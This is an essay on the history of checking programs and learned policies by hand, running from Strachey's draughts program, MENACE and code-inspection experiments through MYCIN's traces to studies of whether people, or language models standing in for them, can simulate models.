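The British computer scientist Christopher Strachey published a program for draughts (checkers) in *System Analysis and Programming*, a 1966 article for *Scientific American*. He wrote it in CPL, a language that no computer could yet run, and warned readers that the program "has not been run on a machine" and probably still contained errors. *Prescient but Not Perfect* describes how Peter Norvig, then director of research at Google, ran it more than 40 years later. He wrote a translator from CPL into Python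 and added the parts that Strachey had left out.

The program was about 70 lines long, and Norvig found it almost entirely correct. It lacked one closing parenthesis, possibly because of a typesetter's mistake. Strachey had also used the same symbol for an empty list and an empty set of squares, and had described two functions as joining lists when the program passed them single items. Once these problems were resolved, ordinary pieces moved and captured correctly.

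The article's explanation matched the program less well. In the text, the function that rates a position takes only the position as input, but in the program it also takes the number of moves the search has already looked ahead. A person following the text would have run a somewhat different program from the printed one.

Norvig found one probable error, in the way the program keeps track of kings, but allowed that he might have misunderstood Strachey. The program stores each set of squares as a row of zeros and ones, with a 1 for every square in the set. After a move, it updates the set of kings, K, with this expression, as printed in Norvig's own copy of the essay, *Systems Analysis and Programming*:

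K − ψ ∧ K + Xk

Here ψ is the square of a captured piece, if there is one, and ∧ keeps only the squares that two sets share. When a king moves, Xk is its new square minus its old one. Norvig couldn't see how this gave the right set, so he replaced it with an expression that removes the old square separately. His version then passed all his tests.

Working through one move by hand suggests that Strachey was right after all. In this move, a lone king goes from square 14 to square 18 without capturing anything. Norvig's translator did not adjust the order of operations, and Python does additions and subtractions before ∧, so it evaluates the expression as (K − ψ) ∧ (K + Xk). The first bracket contains square 14, and the second contains squares 14 and 18. Only square 14 is in both, so the king stays on 14 instead of moving to 18.

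Now do ∧ first, and treat each row of zeros and ones as an ordinary binary number, so that square 14 is 2¹⁴ and square 18 is 2¹⁸:

2¹⁴ − 0 + (2¹⁸ − 2¹⁴) = 2¹⁸

The king is only on square 18. This reading also explains two details that otherwise look pointless. Subtracting the old square inside Xk takes the king off it, and ψ ∧ K ensures that the program subtracts a captured piece only if it was a king.

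Norvig took plus and minus in CPL to mean adding squares to a set and removing them, not arithmetic. With that meaning, the king would end up on both squares even if ∧ came first. CPL had no complete formal description, so Strachey's intention is hard to settle, but every part of the expression is necessary if plus and minus are arithmetic. Running the program on a machine drew attention to this expression, and a few lines of hand calculation then cast doubt on the verdict. This check was possible because Norvig had published all his changes and explained how his translator handled the order of operations.

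### MENACE, a learned policy in matchboxes

The Logic Theorist and Strachey's program follow rules that people wrote. Donald Michie, who had helped devise the chess program Machiavelli, built a machine whose policy changes as it plays. He had little chance of getting computer time, so he made it from matchboxes and colored beads and called it MENACE, the Matchbox Educable Noughts and Crosses Engine. It plays noughts and always moves first.

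Each box stands for a position the machine can face, and each color of bead stands for a move (Michie, 1963, *Experiments on the mechanization of game-learning*). To choose a move, the operator finds the box for the current position, shakes it and tilts it forward so that a partition at the front separates one bead from the rest. The chance of a move is therefore the number of beads of its color divided by the total number in the box. Together, the boxes and beads form a complete policy, since they specify the probability of each action in each situation.

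Michie counted 287 positions, treating rotations and reflections of the board as the same. Later builders disagree with his count. Rodney Brooks, in *Machine Learning Explained*, gets 304, made up of 1, 12, 108 and 183 boxes for the machine's four successive moves. Brooks notes that Michie gave 288 in a 1986 paper. If Michie's set was short of boxes, the operator could have met a position with no box and had to improvise, though Michie's paper doesn't mention this happening.

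A box for the first move starts with four beads of each color, a box for the second move with three, a box for the third with two, and a box for the fourth with one. After a loss, the operator takes away the bead drawn from each open box. After a draw, the operator returns each bead to its box with one more of the same color, and after a win, with three more.

The opening box has 12 beads at the start, four each for a corner, a side and the center. Say the center bead comes out and the machine wins. The box then holds seven center beads out of 15, and the chance of opening in the center rises from 33% to 47%. A box for the fourth move, with one bead for each of three squares, changes much more:

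| Result of the game | Chance of the same first move next time | Chance of the same fourth move next time |
|---|---|---|
| Before any games | 4/12 = 33% | 1/3 = 33% |
| Win | 7/15 = 47% | 4/6 = 67% |
| Draw | 5/13 = 38% | 2/4 = 50% |
| Loss | 3/11 = 27% | 0/2 = 0% |

Michie chose the bead numbers so that the odds of late moves would change faster than those of early ones, because a late move probably has more to do with the result.

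Brooks shows how to operate the machine without any judgment. The operator receives the board as a string of nine characters and looks it up in a printed table, which gives a box number and one of eight keys for converting a bead's color into a square. The table needs 2,201 entries because it lists every rotation and reflection separately. An operator who only matches strings doesn't need to know that this is a game, and so has much less opportunity to repair the policy than someone working from a card in English.

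Michie's 1963 paper leaves one gap, which is what to do when a box runs out of beads. Twelve losses in a row would empty the opening box of a new machine. Oliver Child, who built a copy and describes it in Chalkdust's *Menace*, treats an empty box as a resignation. When he trained a computer version against a perfect opponent, the opening box kept running out, so he put more beads in it. Brooks never removes the last bead, which makes a different policy under the same name, MENACE.

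Michie's own computer version cannot be used to check the matchboxes either, because its learning rule multiplied the odds of a move instead of adding beads. With a multiplier of 2, for instance, a win changes odds of 2 to 3 into 4 to 3, which raises the move's probability from 40% to 57%. The program ran on a Pegasus 2 computer and played about a game a second. In the trial against random play, it never became infallible, and Michie thought the rewards were so strong that it had settled on moves from too little evidence.

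The person playing against MENACE also affected what it learned. Brooks writes that Michie reported MENACE winning most of its games after only 220, but that neither Brooks nor others who simulated it could match this result. Brooks suspects that Michie chose his training games carefully and then played fairly randomly against the trained machine.

Brooks trained simulated machines for 4,000 games each to measure how much a machine's training opponent affects its play. A machine trained against a perfect player drew every game against that player but lost 14% of its games against a player who moved at random. A machine trained against the random player lost 6% of its games against that player and 72% against the perfect one.

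The first of these machines would pass an automated evaluation against its training opponent without losing, but opening its boxes would show where the policy has learned nothing. The box for a position that never came up in training still holds its original beads, so an inspector can find these gaps without playing a game. Checking all 304 boxes would take about five hours at a minute each. Testing the machine against other opponents would also reveal losses, as Brooks's test did, but not which boxes caused them.

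The beads show which move MENACE will probably make, but not whether there is a good reason for it. Child trained his computer version against random play and found that it sometimes made irrational moves, because those moves had won against a careless opponent and been reinforced. A lucky win adds the same three beads as a deserved one. MENACE also has no representation of three in a row, so an inspector who finds a box where it has learned to block a line can't infer whether it will block a similar line in another position.

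After 4,000 games, Brooks's simulated noughts-and-crosses machines could hold more than 35,000 beads, with as many as 6,500 of one color in one box. Counting them all by hand, at one bead a second, would take nearly ten hours. Larger games have too many positions for each to have its own box, so many later learned policies use the weights of a neural network instead.

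## Reading programs compared with testing them, 1976–1991

The early hand runs had no control group, so nobody could say whether a few test runs would have caught the same faults. In the 1970s software engineers began to make that comparison by having some programmers read a program and others test it on a computer, then comparing the faults each group found. People had written these programs, and the readers usually had a specification to check them against, so their job was easier than reading a learned policy.

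### Desk checking

Desk checking means working through a program on paper, usually with a trace table that has a column for each value that matters and a row for each step. The routine below is a simplified version of one that Basili and Selby gave participants in their experiment (*Comparing the Effectiveness of Software Testing Strategies*, 1985). It adds numbers to a list and should ignore any new ones once the list holds five.

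For each new number:

1. If the length is at most 5, add 1 to the length and store the number at that position.
2. Otherwise, ignore the number.

The list starts empty, and seven numbers arrive.

| Number | Length before | Is length ≤ 5? | Length after | Position filled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0 | yes | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | yes | 2 | 2 |
| 8 | 2 | yes | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | yes | 4 | 4 |
| 9 | 4 | yes | 5 | 5 |
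| 4 | 5 | yes | 6 | 6 |
| 6 | 6 | no | 6 | none |

In the sixth row the list is already full, but 5 ≤ 5 is true, so the routine stores a sixth number. Programmers call this an off-by-one error. The condition should be "less than 5".

Any test with five numbers or fewer would miss this fault, and so would the obvious test of adding six numbers and checking the length of the list. The routine that reports the length wrongly subtracts 1, so the two faults cancel out and the program returns 5, as the specification requires. Printing the full list would expose the first fault, and checking the length of a shorter list would expose the second, but the trace table shows the sixth number being added regardless of what the program reports afterward.

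The table works only if the person writes down what the instruction does. Someone who knows that the list holds five could easily put "no" in the sixth row, much as the people running the Logic Theorist probably repaired its substitution rule without noticing. The choice of input matters too, since tracing only three numbers would not reveal the error.

### Fagan's inspections

IBM turned reading into a formal group procedure, which Fagan, in *Design and code inspections to reduce errors in program development*, described in 1976. A team normally has four members: the designer, the coder, a tester, and a moderator, preferably from an unrelated project, who runs the meeting. The work has five stages:

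1. **Overview:** the designer explains the design to the team. Code inspections can skip this stage.
2. **Preparation:** each member studies the material alone, with a list of common errors and the clues that give them away.
3. **Inspection:** a reader, usually the coder, paraphrases the material aloud, covering every piece of logic and taking every branch at least once. The others look for errors but don't discuss how to fix them.
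4. **Rework:** the designer or coder fixes the errors.
5. **Follow-up:** the moderator checks the fixes. If more than 5% of the material has changed, the team inspects all of it again.

The third stage is the closest to hand execution, but the reader describes what each branch does and does not have to calculate with particular values. For operating systems and similar software, Fagan allowed for 125 lines an hour in preparation and 150 in the meeting. At those rates, four people would spend a total of about 59 hours on 1,000 lines before fixing any errors. Fagan limited meetings to two hours because most teams found fewer errors after that.

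In an IBM study of part of an operating system, inspections raised coding productivity by 23%. Later testing found 38% fewer errors per thousand lines in the inspected code than in code reviewed in walk-throughs, which are less formal group reviews. At the insurance company Aetna, inspections of a 4,439-line program found 38 errors per thousand lines. Testing then found another 8 per thousand, and the acceptance test and six months of use found none, so inspections caught 82% of all the errors found.

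That figure does not show that reading works better than testing. The inspectors went first, so the testers could find only the errors that were left. The testers might have caught many of the same 38 errors if they had gone first. Fagan expected the meeting to turn up far more errors than preparation, but in a later study of 20 design inspections at AT&T, only about 5% of the faults first came to light in the meeting. The participants had found nearly all of them by reading on their own beforehand.

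### Early experiments

A fair comparison needs different people to look for the same faults by different methods. William Hetzel ran such an experiment in 1976 with 39 students and professionals and three programs of 64 to 170 statements. The readers did worse than the testers, according to Lott and Rombach's 1996 survey, *Repeatable Software Engineering Experiments for Comparing Defect-Detection Techniques*.

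Glenford Myers had 59 experienced professionals look for faults in a program, and reported the results in *A controlled experiment in program testing and code walkthroughs/inspections* (1978). The program arranged text into lines and had 63 statements and 15 known faults. Sixteen people tested it with only the specification, 16 tested it with the specification and the code, and 27 worked in teams of three that read the code and then met to discuss it. The three methods did not differ significantly in how many faults they found, and on average people found only about a third. The reading teams spent the most time per fault.

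Myers could not balance the groups by experience, and Lott and Rombach note that people tended to get the method they already knew best. Pairs who tested the program independently and then pooled their findings got the best results in Myers's experiment. If each person had an independent one-in-three chance of finding any given fault, two people would together find 1 − (2/3)² ≈ 56% of the faults on average. Real pairs would gain less if both people tended to miss the same difficult faults.

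### Basili and Selby's comparison

Basili and Selby, who published their results in a journal in 1987, ran the experiment three times, with 74 people in all. The first two groups consisted of 29 and 13 advanced students. The third had 32 professionals from NASA and a contractor, with an average of ten years' experience. Four programs of 145 to 365 lines contained 34 faults, at least 19 of which the original programmers had made themselves. Each person worked on three programs and used a different method on each:

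- **Code reading:** the person works out what each small piece of the program does, combines these descriptions into one for the whole program, and compares it with the specification.
- **Functional testing:** the person chooses test inputs from the specification, without seeing the code, and checks the outputs.
- **Structural testing:** the person reads the code and chooses inputs that make every statement run at least once, then checks the outputs against the specification.

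The table gives the average number of faults found per program, with the number found per hour in parentheses.

| Group | Code reading | Functional testing | Structural testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 professionals | 5.1 (3.3) | 4.5 (1.8) | 3.3 (1.8) |
| 29 students | 4.1 (1.9) | 4.5 (1.6) | 3.3 (1.4) |
| 13 students | 3.0 (0.6) | 3.8 (1.2) | 3.1 (1.2) |

For the professionals, this works out to about 60% of the faults for reading, 50% for functional testing and 39% for structural testing. They spent an average of 2¾ hours on a program, with no significant difference between methods. Reading was clearly the best method for this group, even though they had mostly used functional testing before and thought it worked best. In the larger student group, reading and functional testing did about equally well, and both beat structural testing. The smaller student group showed no significant differences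 between methods. NASA's summary, *A comparison of software verification techniques*, reports that code reading detected the most errors at the lowest cost, but this is true only of the professionals.

People checked the outputs of these tests by eye, unlike in today's automated evaluations. The professionals' test inputs produced visible signs of 5.6 faults per program on average, more than the 5.1 that the readers found. But the testers noticed only about 70% of the visible faults. A scoring program with the right answer for every input would have caught them all, and reading would have lost its lead, though someone would first have had to supply those answers.

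The professionals also guessed what share of the faults they had found. They guessed 75% on average, but the true figure was 50%. Readers' guesses matched their actual results most closely, with a correlation of 0.79, compared with 0.57 for structural testers and no correlation for functional testers. So reading gave people a better idea of whether they had done well or badly. Readers may still have been overconfident, because guesses that are always 25 points too high correlate perfectly with the true figures.

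### Different methods, different faults

The methods also differed in the kinds of fault they found. The figures below cover all 74 people and omit three small categories, which contain six faults in total.

| Kind of fault | Number | Code reading | Functional testing | Structural testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interface: one part makes a wrong assumption about another part or its input | 13 | 47% | 31% | 25% |
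| Computation: a calculation gives the wrong value | 8 | 71% | 64% | 59% |
| Control: the program takes the wrong path | 7 | 43% | 67% | 49% |

One of the interface faults was in a program that kept a list of publications. The program gave each publication a three-letter key and used the key ZZZ internally to mark the end of the input. If a real publication had that key, the program ignored it and everything after it. There are 17,576 possible keys, so a tester who picked them at random would almost never try ZZZ, but anyone reading the code can see it. In cases like this, reading avoids the sampling problem that makes hand runs so inefficient.

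Control faults can be easier to see in a program's output than in its code. The text formatter, for example, printed an unwanted blank before the first word of almost every text. A tester sees the blank on the first run, while a reader has to track several conditions at once to predict it.

Structural testing did poorly even though the two groups of testers ran 97% of the programs' statements on average. Coverage did not correlate with the number of faults found. Running a faulty statement doesn't reveal the fault if the program still gives the right answer for that input, and no input can run a statement the programmer forgot to write.

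### Replications

Later experiments did not confirm reading's advantage. Erik Kamsties and Christopher Lott repeated the comparison with students in 1995, using three C programs of 260 to 282 lines. In the second of their two runs, with 23 students, they found no significant difference in the share of failures the students observed, as Lott and Rombach report. They also asked students to locate the faults behind the failures. Readers and functional testers located about the same share, although the task should have favored readers, who already know which line is wrong when they find a fault. Roper, Wood and Miller, in *An Empirical Evaluation of Defect Detection Techniques*, had 47 students use the three methods on small C programs and found the methods broadly similar too.

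All of these replications used students, so reading may still work better for experienced programmers, although Myers's participants were experienced and his reading teams had no advantage. Basili and Selby suggest that the earlier experiments used different styles of reading, but that doesn't fit Hetzel's experiment very well, because his readers also described small pieces of code and combined the descriptions.

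The more reliable finding is that each method misses many faults and that the methods miss different ones. Even the best group found only about 60% of the faults in programs of at most 365 lines, so an auditor who reads a program carefully and finds no faults has fairly weak evidence that there are none.

### The Darlington shutdown software

The inspection at the Darlington nuclear power station in Ontario was far larger than any of these experiments. The plant had two computerized systems for shutting down its reactors, the first of their kind in Canada. The software was already finished and tested when the regulator, the Atomic Energy Control Board, asked the software engineer David Parnas for advice on whether to license it. Parnas found the testing surprisingly rigorous but the requirements documents not detailed enough, according to Lawford (2015), in *Qualification of PVS for systematic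 design verification*.

Parnas recommended dividing the work among three teams. One wrote the requirements as mathematically precise tables, using the existing documents and reactor experts' knowledge. A second derived tables from the code, showing what each part of the program did. A third compared the two sets and tried to prove that they matched. Parnas, Asmis and Madey set out the general approach in *Assessment of safety-critical software in nuclear power plants* (1991).

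A made-up example shows how the comparison works. Suppose the reactor must shut down when a pressure reading reaches 100. The code subtracts 100 from the reading, stores the difference as d, and shuts the reactor down if d is greater than 0. To make the table, the second team eliminates d and writes the rule in terms of the reading alone:

| Reading | Requirement | Code |
|---|---|---|
| Below 100 | keep running | keep running |
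| Exactly 100 | shut down | keep running |
| Above 100 | shut down | shut down |

Tests at 90 and 110 would pass, but the tables differ in the middle row. Together, the three rows cover every possible reading, while a trace table covers only the input that the person chose. For this full coverage, someone has to derive each row correctly and make sure that no case is missing.

The Darlington teams did nearly all of this by hand. One participant later put the cost at about $18 million, apparently by assuming 60 people working 60 hours a week for a year, or about 187,000 hours, at $100 an hour. Parnas wanted inspectors to have quiet time to think, regular breaks and free weekends, but the same participant remembered working 60 to 70 hours a week for a year, as did many others. Tired people make more mistakes, and a mistake in a table can hide a fault or create a false alarm.

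The plant got its license, and its owner, Ontario Hydro, later had the software redesigned. The clearest finding, made before the comparison began, was that despite all the testing, no document described in enough detail what the software was supposed to do. An automated evaluation could not have revealed this, because it takes its right answers from the requirements. Parnas (2002), in *Software Inspections We Can Trust*, wrote that inspecting code with tables "consistently finds subtle errors". This is the opinion of the method's inventor, not a measured comparison with testing. Engineers later used PVS, a program that checks proofs, for work of this kind.

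### Finding one faulty step among 1,024

When a program gives a wrong answer, a person can find the faulty step without checking the whole program. Ehud Shapiro developed a method for this in his 1982 Yale thesis, which became the book *Algorithmic program debugging* (1983). The computer records the run and selects intermediate results, and the person judges whether each one is right.

Suppose a program gives the average of 2, 4 and 9 as 7.5 instead of 5. One procedure correctly added the numbers to get 15, but another counted 2 numbers instead of 3. The counting procedure used no other procedure's results, so the fault must be inside it. In general, a procedure is faulty if it produces a wrong result when every procedure it called gave it a right one.

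For a long run, the quickest approach is to keep halving the part that could contain the fault. In a run of 1,024 sequential steps with a correct starting value and a wrong final one, the person first judges the result of step 512. If it is correct, the fault is in steps 513 to 1,024, and if it is wrong, the fault is in steps 1 to 512. Each answer halves the range, so ten answers narrow 1,024 (2¹⁰) steps to one.

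If the fault is at step 700, the person finds that the results of steps 512, 640, 672, 688, 696, 698 and 699 are right and those of steps 768, 704 and 700 are wrong. Step 700 therefore turned a right value into a wrong one. Checking every step at a minute each would have taken 17 hours. In most real programs, some procedures call several others, so the record of a run branches like a tree and rarely divides into exact halves. A similar search still saves a lot of work.

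The method assumes several things:

- The record contains every intermediate result, and the run comes to an end.
- The person can tell whether any of these results is right, which usually takes a specification of the intermediate steps as well as of the final answer.
- A value that goes wrong stays wrong. If a later fault cancels an earlier one, as in the list program, a right result in the middle doesn't prove that every step before it was right.
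- The person answers every question correctly. Someone who is right 95% of the time has only about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of getting all ten right.

One wrong answer sends the search into the wrong half, and it ends at a step that may be correct. The person can check for this by working through the final step by hand. If the step produces the right result from the value it received, one of the earlier answers was probably wrong.

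The second assumption is the hardest to meet. Shrager had this difficulty when trying to tell the Logic Theorist's normal dead ends from bugs. Algorithmic debugging reduces the number of such judgments but doesn't make any of them easier. A person who has no idea what the value at step 512 should be cannot answer even the first question.

### MYCIN's traces

In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford University built MYCIN, a program that advised doctors on infections and antibiotics. It applied several hundred if-then rules and could show which rule it was using. This feature began as a debugging aid, according to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*. Edward Shortliffe, MYCIN's main developer, added a command that displayed the current rule in the programming language LISP. The team then realized that the same rule in English would partly justify the program's question to a doctor, and wrote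 a translator.

A doctor could trace MYCIN's reasoning exactly, because the rules on the screen were the ones the program had used. While building GUIDON, a program that used MYCIN's rules to teach medical students, William Clancey found that tracing them explained little. In *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (1983), he argued that the rules left out much of the knowledge behind them.

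Clancey (1993), in *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"*, recalls that a rule against giving the antibiotic tetracycline to young children started him thinking. In 1975 he wrote an essay about why such a simple rule was so hard to understand. The medical reason is that tetracycline binds to growing teeth and can stain them permanently. The rule contains neither this fact nor the judgment that avoiding stained teeth usually matters more than using this particular drug. A student who sees only a trace can tell that the child's age triggered the rule, but not whether the age limit is based on biology, law or habit.

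The difference matters most in unusual cases. Clancey points out that experts can break a rule when the situation calls for it because they know what the rule is for. If a child had a life-threatening infection and no other drug would work, a doctor might well accept stained teeth. Someone running MYCIN's rules by hand would have to refuse the drug and could not tell from the rules that this was a mistake.

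The order of a rule's conditions also held unstated knowledge. One rule about meningitis checks that the patient is over 17 before it checks for alcoholism. The age condition mainly stops the program from asking whether a small child is an alcoholic, but in a trace it looks just like a medical reason for the diagnosis.

An automated evaluation on past cases could have shown how often MYCIN's advice agreed with that of experts, and the traces could have shown which rules led to a bad recommendation. Neither would have shown whether a rule that had worked so far was sound. For that, an auditor needed the reasons behind the rule, from a medical textbook or from the person who wrote it. In the 1970s Clancey's group thought of such reasons as objective documentation of why a rule was correct. By 1993 Clancey regarded them as accounts people put together after the fact, which help others interpret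 and improve a rule but don't prove that it is right.

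## Experiments on whether people can run a model, 2016–2026

A doctor could follow every step of a MYCIN trace without learning why a rule was sound. For models learned from data, researchers first had to ask whether people could follow the steps at all. They defined that ability, then measured it in thousands of people.

### Two definitions

The usual definition of simulatability comes from *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016). A model is simulatable if a person can "step through every calculation required to produce a prediction" in a reasonable time. Lipton admitted that "reasonable" is subjective, but argued that, given human limits, people could disagree about it by only a few orders of magnitude.

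Lipton pointed out that a deep enough decision tree could be less transparent than a compact neural network, though researchers often assume that people can run trees and can't run networks. To run a tree, a person answers one yes-or-no question after another until they reach a result. A full tree 20 questions deep contains more than a million questions, and a single run takes 20 comparisons, whereas the network for the small cart needed four multiplications.

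The same tree shows why Lipton suggested two kinds of simulatability, one based on the size of the whole model and the other on the work needed for a single prediction. A person could make a prediction in a few minutes by answering 20 questions, without seeing the other million in the tree.

Matthew Barnett proposed a stricter test in a forum post, *One Way to Think About ML Transparency*. A person studies an algorithm for a few hours, returns all the material, and must then run the algorithm with pen and blank paper, taking as long as necessary. Nobody can memorize large grids of weights in a few hours, so the person would have to work out how the model makes its decisions. A search method with a short procedure passes, even if running it once on paper would take a very long time.

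However, Barnett's test also measures memory. A tree with a thousand unrelated questions fails it even if each question is clear, and someone with an extraordinary memory could pass it with a network they didn't understand.

### Worksheets for 1,000 people

In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019), Slack, Friedler and colleagues tested Lipton's kind of simulatability on 1,000 people who signed up online. Each person ran a decision tree, a logistic regression and a tiny neural network, in random order. All three models answered yes or no. A logistic regression works like one unit of the cart's network, except that it turns the total into a probability instead of applying ReLU.

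The researchers used synthetic data and labeled the inputs a, b, c and so on, so that participants couldn't rely on common sense about the subject. Each model took two, three or five inputs. The researchers dropped a planned ten-input version because some people in the pilot runs took far too long.

People followed a diagram for the tree. For the other two models, they filled in a worksheet with a blank for every product and total, which required only arithmetic. The worksheet's last formula used 2.7 instead of e (about 2.718). This changes the probability slightly but never the answer, which depends only on whether the total is above or below zero.

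For a second question, people had to give the new answer after a slight change to one input. They could see their earlier working but had no blanks in which to repeat it. Half of the correct answers were yes, and half of the changes reversed the answer, so guessing would be right 50% of the time on either question.

The analysis covers the 930 people who said they had fully tried and who also solved a simple addition problem.

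| Model | Correct on the first input | Correct on the changed input | Correct on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 717 (77%) | 719 (77%) | 594 (64%) |
| Logistic regression | 592 (64%) | 579 (62%) | 425 (46%) |
| Neural network | 556 (60%) | 499 (54%) | 337 (36%) |
| Independent guesses | 465 (50%) | 465 (50%) | about 233 (25%) |

These percentages overstate how well people did the task. If everyone either ran the network correctly or guessed, a score of 60% would mean that only about 20% ran it correctly, because half of the other 80% would guess right. The same calculation gives 27% for logistic regression and 54% for trees. The share of runs without mistakes may be even lower, since an arithmetic error often leaves a yes-or-no answer unchanged.

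On the changed input, Slack and colleagues could not distinguish people's answers for the network from guessing, using a test made stricter to account for all 28 comparisons they had considered. Without that adjustment, the result would have passed the usual 5% threshold, because guessing would produce a result at least this far from 50% about 3% of the time. People were therefore at most slightly better than guessing.

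Some of the network runs took more than 30 minutes. Slack and colleagues also counted the operations a computer performs for each input, including comparisons and lookups. A run through five levels of a tree took 17 operations, and a run through ten took 32. For trees, accuracy fell as the count rose, but the other two models showed no clear trend. People consistently failed on the largest networks, and the researchers suggest that people may struggle beyond about 100 operations. Only networks required that many operations, so the difficulty could come from the number of operations or from something else about networks. GPT-2 performs 124 million multiplications per token, more than a million times the suggested limit.

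The paper is inconsistent about the size of its networks. The text describes one hidden layer (a layer between input and output) with three units, but the worksheet printed in the paper has two such layers. With two inputs, the extra layer raises the number of multiplications from 9 to 18, a large difference in a study of how much calculation people can manage.

### What the worksheet's network computes

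The printed worksheet also shows how different running a model is from predicting it. Its inputs are a = −85 and b = −17. The first layer gives 206.54, 16.42 and 0. All three sums in the second layer are negative (−0.83, −221.19 and −85.06), so ReLU sets them to zero. The last step adds −4.78 to zero, and the answer is no.

The second question changes a to −89. Someone who understood the working could tell without calculating anything that the answer is still no, because the first of those sums doesn't depend on the inputs and the change pushes the other two even further below zero.

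Given its weights, this network answers yes if a is 0 or more and no if a is negative, for all whole-number inputs with b from −200 to 200. Within that range, a person could get the network's answer by checking whether a is negative instead of doing the 18 multiplications on the worksheet. But someone can fill in every blank correctly without noticing this, because the worksheet directs attention to one product at a time.

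### The Chinese room

In *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), the philosopher John Searle based a famous argument on a person who follows a program without understanding what it is about. He was arguing against what he called strong AI, the view that a computer with the right program literally understands things and that its program explains how people understand them. His main example was a program by Roger Schank and colleagues that answered questions about stories. Given a story in which a man is served a burned hamburger and storms out without paying, the program can answer that he didn't eat it, though this isn't stated in the story.

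The argument has four steps:

1. Searle, who knows no Chinese, sits in a locked room with Chinese texts and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him how to match Chinese symbols by their shapes alone.
2. People outside send in questions in Chinese. He follows the rules and sends back symbols that nobody can tell from a native speaker's answers.
3. He is doing everything that a computer running the program would do, but he doesn't understand a word of the stories.
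4. A computer running the program has nothing that he lacks. Running a program is therefore not enough for understanding.

The best-known objection, the systems reply, is that although the man doesn't understand Chinese, the system as a whole does. The system includes the man, the rules, the scratch paper and the stock of symbols.

Searle answered that the man could memorize the rules and symbols, do all the calculations in his head and leave the room. He would then contain the whole system and still not understand Chinese. A defender could reply that the man now contains a second system, separate from the one that understands English, and that this one does understand Chinese. Searle thought this begged the question, since the only evidence that the second system understands is its correct answers, and the dispute is about whether correct answers are enough. But Searle also assumes something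 the defender denies, that no part of a man can understand what the man himself doesn't.

An auditor doesn't have to settle this dispute, because both sides accept that the man can run the program perfectly without understanding Chinese. A faultless hand run therefore doesn't prove that the person understood the policy. The man who memorizes everything would even pass Barnett's blank-paper test.

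People may still learn something from running a policy, because Searle assumes that the man learns no Chinese; he didn't observe anyone following such rules for a year. An auditor may also know what the inputs stand for, such as the cart's speed and nearness to an obstacle. And a person can predict a policy without knowing what its symbols mean. For example, the rule about whether a is negative predicts the worksheet's network very well, although a stands for nothing.

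### Noticing a model's mistakes

Even someone who can predict a model may fail to notice when its output is wrong. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments on this, in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Some people saw the model's weights and others only its predictions. The model used either two features, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, or eight. On ordinary apartments, all versions gave the same rounded predictions.

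The two-feature model is easy to run by hand because it only adds $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot to a fixed amount. In the first experiment, people guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate of the price. People who could see the two weights guessed the predictions best, while those who could see all eight did worse than people who saw none.

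The last apartment was invented and had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The two extra bathrooms added $700,000 to the model's prediction, which the researchers considered far too high. People who could see the model's weights corrected the prediction less than people who couldn't. The second experiment used prices at a tenth of the New York level and had the same result.

In the third experiment, people estimated every price before they learned anything about the model, and seeing its weights made no difference to how well they corrected its mistakes. In the fourth, nobody had to guess the model's predictions, and half of the people saw a warning when an apartment had an unusual combination of rooms. Seeing the weights again made people correct the model less if they got no warning, but the difference was not significant among those who got one.

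Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the numbers distracted people from the odd apartment, which fits the effect of the warning. They also suspected anchoring, where people's later estimates move toward a number they have just worked out. Anchoring may have contributed to the results of the first two experiments, where people guessed the model's prediction first, but it can't be the full explanation because the effect returned in the fourth.

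The practical lesson for a hand run is to write down the right output before calculating the policy's output. The third experiment supports this, but not conclusively, because it differed from the first two in other ways, such as having a shorter training phase.

Visible weights did help the researchers find the mistake. They saw that the model gave bathrooms a high weight regardless of the rest of the apartment, so they invented an apartment that would expose the problem. The participants, however, had to price one apartment after another. Being able to see the calculation seems more useful for choosing a test case than for judging whichever case comes next.

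### Explanations in place of calculations

When a model is too large to run by hand, developers can offer people a short explanation of its output instead. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested whether such explanations help people predict what a model will do. They collected 2,166 answers from 32 students with some training in computer science or statistics. The students predicted the outputs of two neural networks, one that rated excerpts from movie reviews as positive or negative and one that classified whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year.

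The students predicted the networks' outputs, studied explanations, and then made the same predictions again. Some predictions were for new inputs, and others were for edited versions of an input whose output the student already knew. Hase and Bansal chose inputs so that the networks were wrong half the time, which meant a student who just gave the true answer would do no better than chance.

Before seeing any explanations, students were right 63% of the time on reviews and 71% on incomes. Only two of the results showed a clear improvement:

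- **LIME** lists the features that most affect the output for inputs close to the one in question. It raised accuracy on incomes by 11 percentage points.
- **Prototypes** compare the input with a similar example that the model has learned. They raised accuracy on edited inputs by 9.5 points.

Even these two gains call for some caution, because the main results include 20 comparisons at the 5% level, and on average one would appear significant by chance if no explanation worked.

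One film review shows how a correct explanation can be useless for prediction. The network rated a sentence calling the film "bittersweet" as positive. When "bittersweet" was replaced with "teary" and two other words were changed, it rated the sentence as negative. According to one type of explanation, the presence of "bittersweet" made a positive rating very likely. This gave students no information about how the network would rate the sentence without that word. After students had seen explanations of various types, only 7 of 13 answers were right.

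Students also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for an output. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings went with better predictions. A combination of four methods got some of the highest ratings but did not clearly improve predictions. The code readers in Basili and Selby's experiment had a much better sense of how well they had done, but they were judging their own work, not an explanation they had been given.

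### Language models in place of people

Studies like these are slow and expensive, so researchers have started to use language models as test subjects. The test in *ConSim* (Poché, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) has three phases. The language model first reads a description of the task, then sees examples of the studied model's predictions, and finally predicts that model's outputs on new inputs. Explanations can appear in the first two phases but not in the third, where they might give away the answer. The score is the share of outputs that the language model predicts correctly.

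The researchers used GPT-4o-mini as the subject and ran 24,560 combinations of datasets, models and explanations for about $7. They said the method could approximate a study with people and show where one would be worth the money, but could not replace one.

In September 2026, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, a group with some of the same members, reported a serious problem in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*. Language models scored above 70% on several datasets when given only the task description and the names of the possible answers, without any examples or explanations.

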